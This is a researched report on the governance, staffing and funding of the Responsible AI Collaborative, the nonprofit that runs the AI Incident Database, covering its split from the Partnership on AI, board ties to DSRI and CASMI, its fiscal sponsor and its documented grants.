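# The Responsible AI Collaborative: how the AI Incident Database is governed, staffed and funded

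## How the database moved from the Partnership on AI to its own nonprofit

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public, open-source catalogue of events in which AI systems harmed people or nearly did. Anyone can search it, download it or submit a case. It held more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025, including deepfake investment scams, data leaks and collisions of cars on autopilot, according to the Virginia Commonwealth University blog post *The AI Incident Database* (2025). The Responsible AI Collaborative (RAIC), a small US nonprofit, operates the website, according to the database's *Privacy Policy*. On the site's *About* page, RAIC calls itself "an organization chartered to advance the AI Incident Database."

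The catalogue is organized into incidents and reports. An incident is a single harmful event or near harm, with its own number. A report is an article or other document about the event, and one incident may have many. Incident 3, for example, covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner. It had 18 reports when Sean McGregor, the machine learning researcher who founded the AIID, introduced the database to other researchers in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). People disagreed about how much the technology and human factors had each contributed to the crashes, and McGregor wanted users to find the competing accounts side by side. He also treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest in an incident.

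RAIC has run the database since 2022. Before that, the AIID belonged loosely to the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups that several large technology firms set up in 2016. The database's early documents do not clearly define its relationship to PAI.

### From late 2018 to the public launch

McGregor dates the start of his work to late 2018 in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), a post on the AIID's blog. He was then a consultant, serving as technical lead for the XPRIZE Foundation's IBM Watson AI XPRIZE competition, and he describes the database as part of that work in *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety. The Partnership on AI's account in *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, a January 2021 post, differs slightly, saying that the project "sprang directly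 from the needs of the PAI research community." Both accounts can be true, since XPRIZE was a PAI partner and McGregor represented it there. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an outside paper, credits McGregor with initiating the database and PAI with sponsoring it, which best fits the rest of the record.

McGregor modeled the database on aviation safety records and on computer security's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Aviation authorities keep searchable records of accidents and of less serious events that raised the risk of one, and he credited this practice with part of the long decline in air travel deaths. The CVE list gives every publicly known software flaw a number that anyone can cite. AI had nothing comparable in 2018. A few individuals kept lists of failures in Google Docs or on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and anyone worried about a particular product had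 to search the links by hand.

The AIID began with those private lists. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, two of the list keepers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, supplied the first links. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, searched Google for key words from those links, opened the promising results on the first three pages and kept those with good information about a real event. Yoon left out hypothetical cases, academic exercises and cases without real harm. The method could find only incidents that the popular or research press had already covered. According to the same page, readers should treat the collection as a sample of "public incidents" and not of everything the industry knows about.

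PAI opened the database to the public on 18 November 2020 with McGregor's post *When AI Systems Fail*. It then held more than 1,000 reports, covering 93 incidents by the newsletter Dynamically Typed's count. In July 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) announced a first complete set of categories for the incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had devised the categories and applied them. By then, tens of thousands of people from 157 countries had visited the database.

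### What the Partnership on AI supplied

PAI gave the project money, but the amount does not appear in the project's early papers and posts. In the 2020 paper, McGregor thanks Jingying Yang and ABOUT ML, a PAI project on how developers should document machine learning systems, "for sponsoring this work." PAI also gave staff time. Yang and Christine Custis contributed significantly to the early stages "via their roles with the Partnership on AI," according to the AI Incident Database, which also lists Yoon, who assembled the first reports, as a PAI contractor at the time.

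PAI also gave the database a platform. It announced the database on its own blog, hosted the code under its own GitHub account and presented the project to the US government. In August 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was asking for advice on a framework for managing AI risk, and most of the reply from the Partnership on AI (2021) was about the AIID.

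Many of the first reports came from people who worked at PAI's partner organizations. McGregor gave this as a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were all among the companies that appeared most often. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved systems from much smaller organizations.

In a January 2021 post, the Partnership on AI (PAI) described the database as "stewarded by a representative of PAI Partner XPRIZE." This was McGregor, whose regular job was at Syntiant, a chip company. By August, PAI's letter to NIST named two leaders, McGregor and PAI's own Custis, who headed ABOUT ML and PAI's work on fairness, transparency and accountability. The wording about ownership also changed. McGregor's 2020 paper calls the database "a project of the Partnership on AI," the letter calls it "supported by PAI," and PAI's later *Safety Critical AI* page says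 only that PAI "supported the launch." None of these phrases establishes who held the rights to the data or the code before 2022.

PAI also did not judge the incidents. In a 2020 paper, McGregor explained that PAI found it hard to promote any firm norm because technology companies funded it and its board was split between corporate partners and civil society groups. His example was a dataset and competition that Google unveiled in 2018 to reduce bias in image recognition. A PAI working group briefly considered endorsing the project but could not, because members disagreed on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all.

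McGregor designed the AIID to accommodate that disagreement. Incidents at first had numbers but no titles, partly because corporate and nonprofit participants would have struggled to agree on them. PAI partners could each build their own taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting incidents, and users could filter by whichever they trusted. A fairness group might tag incidents for racial bias while a consultancy tagged the same ones by industry. The database would offer no analysis of its own. The AIID adopted this practice of hosting many views without endorsing any as a way to work within PAI, and kept it after becoming an independent project.

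### The new nonprofit in 2022

The first dated sign of the change is a job advertisement that RAIC published on 29 March 2022. The AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* announced that "with a 5x expansion of funding" the database had formed the Responsible AI Collaborative and was hiring. The post gives neither a dollar figure nor a baseline, so readers cannot work out the amount from it. RAIC wanted web engineers and people who knew how to reduce real-world AI incidents. The jobs were fully remote with market pay, and all the work would be open source. Until then the AIID had run on a small team and a good deal of volunteer effort.

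Hiring took under four months. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) reported that the organization had reached full staffing on 12 July, with seven full- and part-time staff and an executive director who had long volunteered for the project. They joined the meeting by video from California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Schwartz, one of the attendees, called RAIC "the new non-profit behind the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database." RAIC's plans included machine translation of incidents, a new taxonomy and software to monitor the news for possible incidents.

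| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2018 | McGregor begins the work |
| 18 November 2020 | PAI launches the AIID publicly with more than 1,000 reports |
| July 2021 | CSET's taxonomy becomes the first to cover the whole database |
| 29 March 2022 | RAIC announces that it exists and is hiring |
| 12 July 2022 | RAIC reaches full staffing |

Some of those plans produced results within the year. In *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*, a December message to subscribers, McGregor (2022) reported that people could submit incidents in 133 languages and read the whole site in English, French or Spanish. Readers could also subscribe to updates on an incident, and a company involved in one could post a response to it.

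It is much less clear why the database needed its own nonprofit. Neither the job advertisement nor Schwartz's post gives a reason for leaving PAI. The advertisement refers readers to a launch report, and the About page still links to a founding report; a fuller account of RAIC's origins would belong there. The shorter statements on the site describe the mission, which is to record past failures so that others do not repeat them, and which was the same under PAI.

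PAI's own publications do not fill the gap. Its annual report for 2021, Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), came out in 2022 and has no mention of the AIID. The list of posts on the Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for the database stops at January 2021. The Partnership on AI's *AI Incident Database* page, which has no date, describes a collection of "more than 1,200 reports," with no word of RAIC or of a transfer. (PAI's figure counts reports, so it does not measure the same thing as the 1,200 incidents of November 2025.)

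The documented cause of the move is money, though RAIC links the new funding to the new organization without explaining why one required the other. Any other motive would have to be inferred from McGregor's statements. In 2020 he described quarrels inside PAI, but in the same passage he called such debates PAI's "greatest asset" as well as a great weakness. In the launch post he hoped the AIID would grow from the product of a small team into "a community-owned infrastructure," without suggesting that this meant leaving PAI. In 2025 he told Into AI Safety that the database should be an "independent collection" useful both to companies, which lose customers over unsafe products, and to regulators. That argument for independence may have been in his mind in 2022, but he did not connect it with that year's events.

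### The federation behind the name

McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the organization is called a "Collaborative" to signal that it "was never meant to be a solo endeavor." He envisioned a federation in which many parties, including companies and governments, would each collect incident data and share it with the others. The AIID would be one collection among several.

Part of the federated system exists. The 2022 paper *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* describes the AIID as the effort of many people and organizations "under the banner of the Responsible AI Collaborative," and singles out CSET, whose Zachary Arnold contributed to the first definition of an incident. But CSET was helping to build RAIC's catalogue, while a federation would need other organizations to keep their own catalogues and exchange entries. McGregor says that after eight years the federated system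 "has not materialized in the way we hoped."

McGregor attributes the companies' reluctance to liability. A company knows more than anyone about why its system failed, but if it records the failure as a harm, it documents what a plaintiff must prove in a lawsuit, and a court can order it to hand over the record. He pointed to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues," such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labeled as harms.

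He thinks the obstacle for governments is political. Officials have coordinated data on security flaws for decades, and most people accept that this helps both business and the public. A government register of AI harms would look more like a list of defective products, and it could raise the legal exposure of powerful firms. The US agency that publishes data on hazardous consumer goods struggled to win that power, and its opponents still contest it. The European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones. H.R. 9333, a bill that reached Congress the week before he wrote, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

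McGregor has advised researchers and governments on six continents, so he is well placed to hear why they hold back. But he argues mostly from incentives and names no company or agency that declined to share its data for these reasons. Liability also better explains why organizations don't share records with outsiders than why they fail to keep any, as his own point about bug reports suggests.

His advice in 2026 is therefore more modest than the founding idea. He advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them as such, and broaden the collection once they have the capacity. A company that followed this advice would learn from its own failures but would not directly add anything to the public catalogue.

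## Who directs the nonprofit and who does the work

The federation that McGregor hoped for has not formed, so a handful of people still run the AIID. Three voting directors oversee RAIC, and McGregor manages it as executive director. One editor, Daniel Atherton, enters most of the incidents. The engineers who build the website work for the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. These details come from RAIC's About page as of July 2026, although parts of that page are years out of date.

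### A board of contributors

According to the AI Incident Database, people and organizations "contributing code, research, and broader impacts" manage the database "in a participatory manner." RAIC asks anyone who wants to help govern it to write to them and say what they intend to contribute. The About page does not explain who picks the directors, how long they serve or how anyone could remove them.

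Each director's biography ends with a description of their contribution. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University's business school, submits incident reports and gives the board "strategic leadership." Heather Frase, a specialist in testing AI systems, has worked on incident research and on frameworks for reporting. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, is still developing a project based on case studies of incidents, so a planned contribution seems to be enough for a seat on the board.

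Many nonprofits choose directors for their independence or their help in raising money. Independent directors have no job at the organization and no business with its staff or suppliers, so they can dismiss an executive or refuse a contract without losing much personally. However, they may know little about the work. Fundraising directors bring in money or know people who have it, but donors may then gain influence over what the organization does.

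PAI's board is partly of this second kind. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page lists board members who work at Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with academics and people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Ford Foundation. Brittany Smith of OpenAI chairs the board's development committee; at nonprofits, "development" usually means fundraising.

RAIC's rule guards against directors who lend only their names, and nobody can get a seat through money alone. It also means RAIC does not have to balance companies against civil society groups, which had made it hard for PAI to agree on norms. But the rule weakens oversight, because directors who contribute to the database judge work they did themselves or with the staff they supervise. It also does nothing to recruit people with money, a drawback for an organization that asks the public for donations, and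 it reserves no place for people whom AI systems have harmed.

### How the board changed

An early, undated version of the AI Incident Database's About page was written roughly between July 2022 and February 2024, judging by its contents. Neama Dadkhahnikoo was then executive director, a title he took in July 2022, and the engineers had not yet moved to DSRI.

| Person | Role on the early page | Role in July 2026 |
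|---|---|---|
| Patrick Hall | Voting member | Voting member |
| Helen Toner | Voting member | Emeritus |
| Sean McGregor | Voting member | Emeritus, and executive director |
| Neama Dadkhahnikoo | Non-voting member and executive director | Former executive director |
| Kit Harris | Non-voting member | Former board observer |
| Heather Frase | None | Voting member |
| Kristian Hammond | None | Voting member |

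Hall is the only person with a vote on both boards. He is also RAIC's principal officer in the tax authority's data, according to Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* profile. On the early page, RAIC called him "the leading contributor" of incident reports. By 2026 it called him "a leading contributor," and he was no longer among the top three on the site's public leaderboards.

Toner was director of strategy at CSET, the Georgetown group that developed the first full taxonomy, and she oversaw that taxonomy. Frase was a senior fellow at CSET before founding her own firm, verAItech, according to the OECD's *Heather Frase* profile. She also sits on the OECD's expert group on AI incidents. Replacing Toner with Frase therefore kept some CSET experience on the board, but not a current CSET officer.

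RAIC has not published the dates of these changes. In February 2024, its board described RAIC as a partnership between organizations that included CSET and the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), Hammond's research center at Northwestern. RAIC was therefore linked to CASMI by then, though Hammond may have joined the board later. The 2026 biographies are unreliable for dating these changes, since Toner's still lists her on OpenAI's board, which she left in November 2023.

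Harris worked for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and was RAIC's contact there. He was a nonvoting observer on RAIC's board, so someone tied to RAIC's funding could advise the board but had no formal control over it. RAIC listed no observer in July 2026.

Emeritus members "hold no governance position within the organization," but McGregor is also executive director. He can hold both roles because a board sets direction and supervises the executive, who runs the daily work. On the early board, McGregor could vote on the supervision of a project he also maintained and edited. He was also RAIC's president, according to Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative* profile, which draws on tax filings. Giving up his vote made the board formally more independent of him, but a founder who still edits incidents probably has considerable influence over three directors with jobs elsewhere.

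### Executive directors and editors

As executive director, Dadkhahnikoo was responsible for "entity and product leadership," as Schwartz put it. He did the job unpaid and outside his work at Google, where he was a product manager for Vertex AI, the company's platform for building machine learning systems.

Scott Cambo succeeded Dadkhahnikoo as executive director, but the date is uncertain. RAIC lists Cambo only as a former executive director. His only dated appearance on the AI Incident Database's *Blog* is in the byline of a call for research papers from 19 July 2023, which doesn't give his title. Cause IQ still lists Dadkhahnikoo as executive director in data from returns that the tax authority received in May 2023 and May 2024. A handover around mid-2023 would be consistent with this, since returns can cover an earlier period, but the evidence is weak.

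It is also unclear when McGregor became executive director. The earliest firmly dated use of his title is in a post he signed in June 2026. He could have taken over at any time in the preceding three years. Kevin Paeth of DSRI, rather than Cambo, signed the same call for papers in August 2024, which may mean Cambo had left by then.

The blog gives a better record of the editors. Khoa Lam joined as database editor in 2022 and wrote most of the monthly incident roundups with Janet Schwartz, who handled operations and strategy. Their last joint roundup appeared in July 2023. In May 2023, Kate Perkins, another former data editor, shared a byline with Lam, Schwartz and Atherton on an article about keeping the database current. Schwartz alone signed the roundups for January and February 2024. Atherton took over with the issue of 5 April 2024 and signed every roundup through August 2026.

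By May 2024 Atherton was an editor of the database and a doctoral candidate in English, according to the IAPP's *Daniel Atherton* profile. He has since finished the doctorate. He now teaches at Georgetown and has the title of lead editor. RAIC names only one other incident editor, McGregor.

The leaderboards in July 2026 listed 902 new incidents for Atherton, 156 for anonymous contributors and 93 for Lam. Atherton also had 3,336 report contributions in total, compared with Lam's 417. These figures measure entries, not hours, and leave out any work editors do to check or correct other people's submissions. Still, RAIC would have trouble replacing him quickly. The roundups have also become less frequent, going from monthly in mid-2024 to every two months that autumn and every three months from late 2025. Lack of time is one possible reason.

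Volunteers do some of the work. According to the Mozilla Foundation, volunteers and staff debated in 2023 whether a fake image of the Pope in a puffer jacket, made as a joke, counted as a harm. Other volunteers collect cases, and students at Hall's university have written analyses of the data for the blog.

### The engineers and DSRI

RAIC hired its first staff through McGregor. In its 2022 advertisement, it told applicants to email him and asked them to describe in one paragraph the most annoying thing about the database and how they would fix it. Of the eight people in place by July, McGregor, Dadkhahnikoo, Lam and Schwartz handled management, editing and operations. César Varela, Pablo Costa and Clara Youdale were web engineers, and Luna McNulty designed and built the parts of the site that users see.

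All four technical staff are later listed under DSRI. RAIC's board announced its partnership with DSRI on 20 February 2024 in the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*. RAIC would act as "steward of the data" and use it to support independent research, while DSRI would continue developing the code and build its own research on AI assessment and consumer safety on the database. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* describes the same terms. Paeth, a former Google software engineer, leads the development work, according to the OECD's *Kevin Paeth* profile.

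This division of work meant that RAIC did not need to employ engineers, whatever the help was worth in cash. RAIC still decided what went into the database, and those decisions give the database its authority. Cause IQ reports that RAIC had no employees in 2023, but people may still have been paid for their work, because a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that spends money on a project's behalf, handled RAIC's expenses.

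However, the data depends on the code, which determines what information the submission form collects, which fields editors can fill in and how readers search. If the editors want a new field, they need DSRI's engineers to build it. RAIC could hire other developers, since the code is open source, but would have to find the money to pay them. The two announcements do not cover how long DSRI's commitment lasts or how much notice it must give before ending it.

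Jill Crisman, then DSRI's executive director, described a somewhat wider role for DSRI than RAIC's board had. In *Learning from the Past*, Crisman (2024) wrote that DSRI would help with "developing and maintaining" the database, and she invited engineers and policymakers to use "our database." The word "our" was probably enthusiasm and not a claim of ownership, since her post presents the work as a partnership with RAIC. Still, her wording makes the division between the two organizations less clear than it was in the February announcement.

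On 2 November 2026, UL Research Institutes announced Kevin Dixon's appointment as the new head of DSRI. That month, the research areas listed on its *Digital Safety* page included chatbots, AI-generated media, AI agents and "AI risk intelligence," with no mention of the AIID. This is weak evidence that DSRI is reducing its support, since a short summary can easily omit a project. But RAIC depends on DSRI for its engineering, and a new director may review what the institute supports.

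### Overlapping roles

McGregor worked at DSRI during the partnership. He was its director of advanced testing research, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *About Us* page, and he appeared as its founding director at the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024*. His job there meant that the engineers could keep working with the person who designed the database. It also gave RAIC's founder a professional stake in the organization that RAIC was choosing as its developer, so he may have had an interest on both sides of the agreement. It is unknown whether he still had a vote on RAIC's board that February.

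He has probably left DSRI since. In September 2025, the OECD's *Sean McGregor* profile described "starting up" the institute as one of his past efforts, and he did not list it among his positions in June 2026. RAIC's About page still listed him as a DSRI director in July 2026.

McGregor is now also a co-founder and the lead research engineer of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and leads work on testing AI agents at the benchmarking group MLCommons, according to MIT's *Sean McGregor* profile. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI systems. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it publicly in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

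AVERI wants to try out audits with AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its backers include foundations, an AI insurance business and some current and former employees of leading AI companies, and that no single donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

These ties could bias an editor in opposite directions. A long list of serious incidents strengthens the case for audits, so an editor might include doubtful cases. AVERI also needs the cooperation of companies that appear in the database, so an editor might treat them gently. There is no public evidence that McGregor has done either. Outsiders can check each entry against its linked source reports, but they cannot easily see which cases an editor rejected.

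Hammond's position matters more for RAIC's dealings with DSRI. When Underwriters Laboratories, DSRI's parent, set up CASMI with Northwestern, DSRI committed $7 million to it over three years. Hammond was CASMI's director in November 2024, according to Northwestern University's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024). DSRI and Northwestern still jointly led the center in July 2026, according to Northwestern's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence* page. If RAIC's board considered complaining about DSRI's work or looking for another developer, Hammond would be voting on a matter that affected a funder of his own center.

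The other two directors have looser ties to DSRI. Its undated people page lists Hall among several outside experts but gives no role. Frase wrote a 2025 paper on lessons for incident editors with McGregor, Atherton and DSRI's Paeth, according to Paeth's list of publications. Co-writing a paper is ordinary in research and gives her no evident financial interest. Hall has a closer link to the staff, because Atherton edits a collection of machine learning resources through Hall Research, where Hall is principal scientist. The lead editor therefore also works with one of the three people who oversee RAIC.

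Earlier appointments raised similar problems because the appointees had ties to companies in the database. Dadkhahnikoo worked for Google while he was RAIC's executive director, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board during part of RAIC's early period. Google was among the companies that appeared most often in the first incidents, and by March 2023 the database's blog was covering incidents involving OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nothing on the public record suggests that either person influenced an entry.

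A conflict-of-interest policy would normally require directors and staff to disclose such ties and stay out of decisions that affect them. RAIC's About page doesn't include one, and the site's footer links only to its terms of use and privacy policy, though RAIC may have an internal policy. UL Research Institutes, a separate organization, links to a page on financial conflicts of interest from its own website. RAIC's board has three members, so if Hammond abstained from a vote about DSRI, Hall and Frase would have to agree for anything to pass.

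## Where the money comes from and what the tax filings show

RAIC reached full staffing in July 2022, as Schwartz reported, and a California foundation granted it $550,000 that year. RAIC's own tax returns show neither the grant nor the cost of that staff. The data aggregator Cause IQ lists two returns, for 2022 and 2023, and puts RAIC's revenue, spending and assets for 2023 at zero. Another aggregator, Granted, puts the assets at $1, probably a nominal entry.

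The explanation is in RAIC's tax filings, where RAIC added after each program description that "all expenses are reported via our fiscal sponsor the Players Philanthropy Fund." This charity, based in Towson, Maryland, paid RAIC's bills and reported them in its own accounts. It presumably also took in donations to RAIC.

RAIC links to its Form 990 and its application for tax exemption on its About page. But anyone who looks only at the headline figures on an aggregator could easily conclude that RAIC is dormant.

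### Legal status and founding date

RAIC is a corporation with an address in Sacramento, California. Its employer identification number (EIN) is 88-1046583. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts. 501c3 Lookup, which aggregates tax authority data, lists July 2023 as the date of the ruling that gave RAIC this status.

RAIC was formed in 2022. It announced itself in March of that year, and its 2022 return reached the tax authority on 16 May 2023, two months before the ruling on its tax exemption. Cause IQ gives 2023 as the year of formation, probably because the aggregator used the year of the ruling. A new US charity can operate and file returns while its application for exemption is pending, and if it applies within 27 months of forming, the exemption normally applies from the date it formed.

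RAIC files Form 990-PF, the yearly return for private foundations. The name is a little misleading here. US law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public one, for instance by showing that it has broad public support. Most private foundations give money away, but RAIC makes no grants. Cause IQ classes it as a private operating foundation, meaning one that runs its own programs. (Granted's profile nevertheless tells readers how to ask RAIC for a grant.)

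Neither aggregator lists a return for 2024 or later. The 2024 return would ordinarily have been due in May 2025, but aggregators often lag behind the tax authority, so a missing return doesn't show that RAIC failed to file.

### How the fiscal sponsor works

The Players Philanthropy Fund sponsors about 600 projects, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* listing. It charges 6% of the money deposited each month and asks applicants for a budget of at least $30,000 a year. In return, it keeps the books, sends donors their tax receipts and processes expenses. Each project gets read-only access to its own bank account, and the sponsor makes the payments.

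A sponsor lets a young organization's donors deduct their gifts from the first day, because the gifts legally go to the sponsor, which already has charitable status. RAIC was hiring more than a year before its own ruling, which may be why it wanted a sponsor. It still reported no spending of its own for 2023, so it seems to have kept the arrangement for at least some months after the ruling.

The Players Philanthropy Fund offers two standard forms of sponsorship. In a "direct project," or Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which hires its workers and pays its suppliers. In a "preapproved grant relationship," or Model C, the project is a separate organization and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants.

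RAIC is a separate corporation, which suggests that its sponsor supported it through grants. But an organization funded this way would normally report the grants as revenue and also report its spending, and RAIC reported neither. Its statement about expenses better fits a project run directly by the sponsor. The work on the database may have taken place inside the sponsor, while the corporation itself handled no money.

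An outsider can learn little about RAIC's budget from its sponsor's tax return. Players Philanthropy Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports $73.2 million in revenue. It combines 583 funds and accounts into single totals of $74.6 million in contributions during the year and $36.3 million held at year-end. It describes the sponsor's main program only as "grants to qualified organizations," and the public copy withholds donors' names.

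The sponsor's revenue was smaller in 2022, at $44.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Players Philanthropy Fund* page. Even then, a $550,000 grant would have been just over 1% of revenue. The sponsor has to itemize larger grants to other US organizations, but that list does not cover money it pays directly to a project's workers and suppliers.

The sponsor had 12 employees in 2024 but filed 753 information returns, which US organizations use mainly to report payments to contractors. Its projects therefore seem to pay most people as contractors. This would fit with Cause IQ listing no employees at RAIC in 2023, though the sponsor's figures are for a later year and cover all its projects.

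RAIC could publish a budget but has not, so the best evidence about its income comes from the organizations that gave it money.

### The Waking Up grant

The largest documented gift is $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation in 2022. The writer Sam Harris is president of the foundation, which usually chooses its own grantees and doesn't take unsolicited proposals. The grant to RAIC was the foundation's biggest that year and made up almost a third of its giving. The foundation said the grant was to support work to maintain the AIID.

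Granted's profile of RAIC mistakenly lists this grant twice, which would bring the total to $1.1 million. GrantExec's *Waking Up Foundation* profile lists it once, among ten grants worth $1,785,000. GrantExec labels the list 2023, but Grantable's *Waking up Foundation* profile lists ten grants totaling $1.8 million for 2022.

The foundation's total spending was also too low to include a second payment of that size. Siviq, which publishes data from the foundation's 2023 return, reports that the foundation spent $1,331,684 that year, $460,932 less than in 2022. It therefore spent $1,792,616 in 2022, only $7,616 more than the total of the ten grants.

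Granted's *Waking Up Foundation* profile suggests how the error arose. It lists the foundation's 2022 giving as $3.6 million, twice the real figure, and counts 29 grants in all. The foundation made ten grants in 2022 and nine in 2023, so Granted reaches 29 only by counting every 2022 grant twice.

The foundation named RAIC as the recipient, but RAIC reported no such income. Most likely, the foundation paid the money to the fiscal sponsor for RAIC's use and entered the name of the project it meant to support. The grant may also be the "5x expansion of funding" that RAIC announced in March 2022, but this is only an inference from the matching year and the amount, which was enough to pay several people.

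Longview Philanthropy may have advised on the Waking Up grant, but this is unconfirmed. According to an early version of the AI Incident Database's About page, Kit Harris, RAIC's contact at Longview, also wrote about Longview's recommendations for its client donors. The AI Incident Database now says that he gave strategic advice "from his position as grant advisor," which suggests he had advised on a grant to RAIC, but neither version names the donor. Granted gives RAIC's location for the Waking Up grant as London, where Longview is based, but this is poor evidence because the same list puts the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Amsterdam.

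None of the Waking Up Foundation's nine grants in 2023 went to RAIC. The foundation's total giving fell to about $1.3 million in 2023 and $705,000 in 2024, so a gift as large as the first would have taken up most of its 2024 budget.

### Other support

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a $100,000 grant to RAIC to support "its work maintaining the AI Incident Database." It placed the grant in its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Helen Toner, one of RAIC's early directors, had worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst. There is no public sign that she played a part in the grant.

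RAIC's third documented grant was for a new kind of work, building tools for auditing AI systems. In March 2023, the Mozilla Technology Fund, which supports open-source projects, chose RAIC as one of eight groups doing this work. Each would receive "up to $50,000," according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* (2023). Jayasuriya (2024) confirmed in *What's Ahead* that the awards were $50,000 each.

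RAIC proposed to use the money to build open AI risk checklists from the database's records of past harms. Such checklists help an auditor identify what could go wrong with a system, before estimating how likely and how serious each problem is. Several auditing firms had built their own but kept them confidential.

Other supporters gave money or services of undisclosed value. PAI sponsored the database at its launch. DSRI supplies the engineering, and RAIC calls DSRI's support "substantial." The About page also has headings for the organization's founding sponsor, the database's founding sponsor, other sponsors and grants, and in-kind sponsors, who provide goods or services instead of cash. It gives no amounts for any of them.

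| Supporter | Support | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Money and staff time, amount unpublished | From the project's early stages | AIID papers and posts |
| Waking Up Foundation | $550,000 | 2022 | GrantExec, Grantable |
| Open Philanthropy | $100,000 recommended | Not given in the grant description | Open Philanthropy |
| Mozilla Technology Fund | $50,000 | 2023 | Jayasuriya |
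| DSRI | Engineering, value unpublished | Since 2024 | UL Research Institutes |

Some of RAIC's income may be recorded under its sponsor's name. Grantable's *Players Philanthropy Fund Inc* profile lists a $171,000 grant to the sponsor from Underwriters Laboratories in 2023. DSRI, which belongs to the same family of organizations as Underwriters Laboratories, announced its partnership with RAIC the following year. But the profile doesn't show the grant's purpose, and the sponsor has hundreds of other projects, so the grant can't be counted as RAIC's money without better evidence.

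The same profile lists 13 grants to the sponsor in 2023 and 2024 from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The profile gives purposes for six of them, including fellowships, an essay contest and AI standards. The AIID does not appear in any of the six descriptions.

### What the grants add up to

The three grants with published amounts come to $700,000:

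$550,000 + $100,000 + $50,000 = $700,000

If all $700,000 passed through the sponsor at the listed rate of 6%, the fee was $42,000 and RAIC had $658,000 to spend. RAIC might have negotiated a different rate, and some of the money might not have gone through the sponsor.

RAIC's income has been at least $700,000, assuming that it received everything Open Philanthropy recommended. That figure excludes individual donations, corporate sponsorship and any grants that donors recorded under the sponsor's name. It also excludes PAI's contribution, though most of that probably came before RAIC existed.

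The total averages $175,000 a year over 2022 to 2025, but that is not an annual budget, because RAIC's costs varied. In 2022 it had its own engineers as well as editors and managers, but from 2024 DSRI developed the code. The grant amounts don't show how quickly RAIC spent the money or whether any was left when it appealed for more.

### The 2026 appeal

In *Funding the AIID*, dated 25 January 2026, McGregor (2026) asked companies, institutions and individuals to help pay for the database. He wrote that it had always run on a tight budget and that its costs had begun to rise. In December 2025, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. In November alone, the site had sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database.

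The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, without advertising. McGregor suspected that AI agents accounted for some of the December traffic, so human readership may have grown less than data transfers did. Agents cost as much to serve as people do but are much less likely to donate.

He listed five uses for the money: hosting, adding and labeling incidents, improving how incidents are collected, maintaining the code, and new projects such as databases for specific kinds of incident. He gave no cost for any of these and no fundraising target, so a donor can't tell whether RAIC needs a few thousand dollars for servers or enough to pay several salaries.

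Hosting may be a smaller problem than editing, because each new incident takes an editor's time. In 2023 McGregor told the Mozilla Foundation that there were so many incidents involving generative AI that RAIC had to improve its editing process quickly. McGregor's appeal also included code maintenance, although DSRI already develops the code. RAIC may want to pay for work that DSRI doesn't cover, or to depend on DSRI less, but McGregor did not mention DSRI in the appeal.

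McGregor hoped to work with foundations on extending the database's impact but thought their money was poorly suited to maintaining it, adding, "please contact us if we are wrong!" Foundations often prefer to fund new projects with a clear end, but a database needs editors and servers every year.

RAIC's two largest documented grants were explicitly for maintaining the database, so some foundations will pay for upkeep. But the Waking Up Foundation did not repeat its grant the following year, and no second grant from Open Philanthropy is on record. The evidence suggests that RAIC was able to raise money for maintenance once but had trouble raising it regularly.

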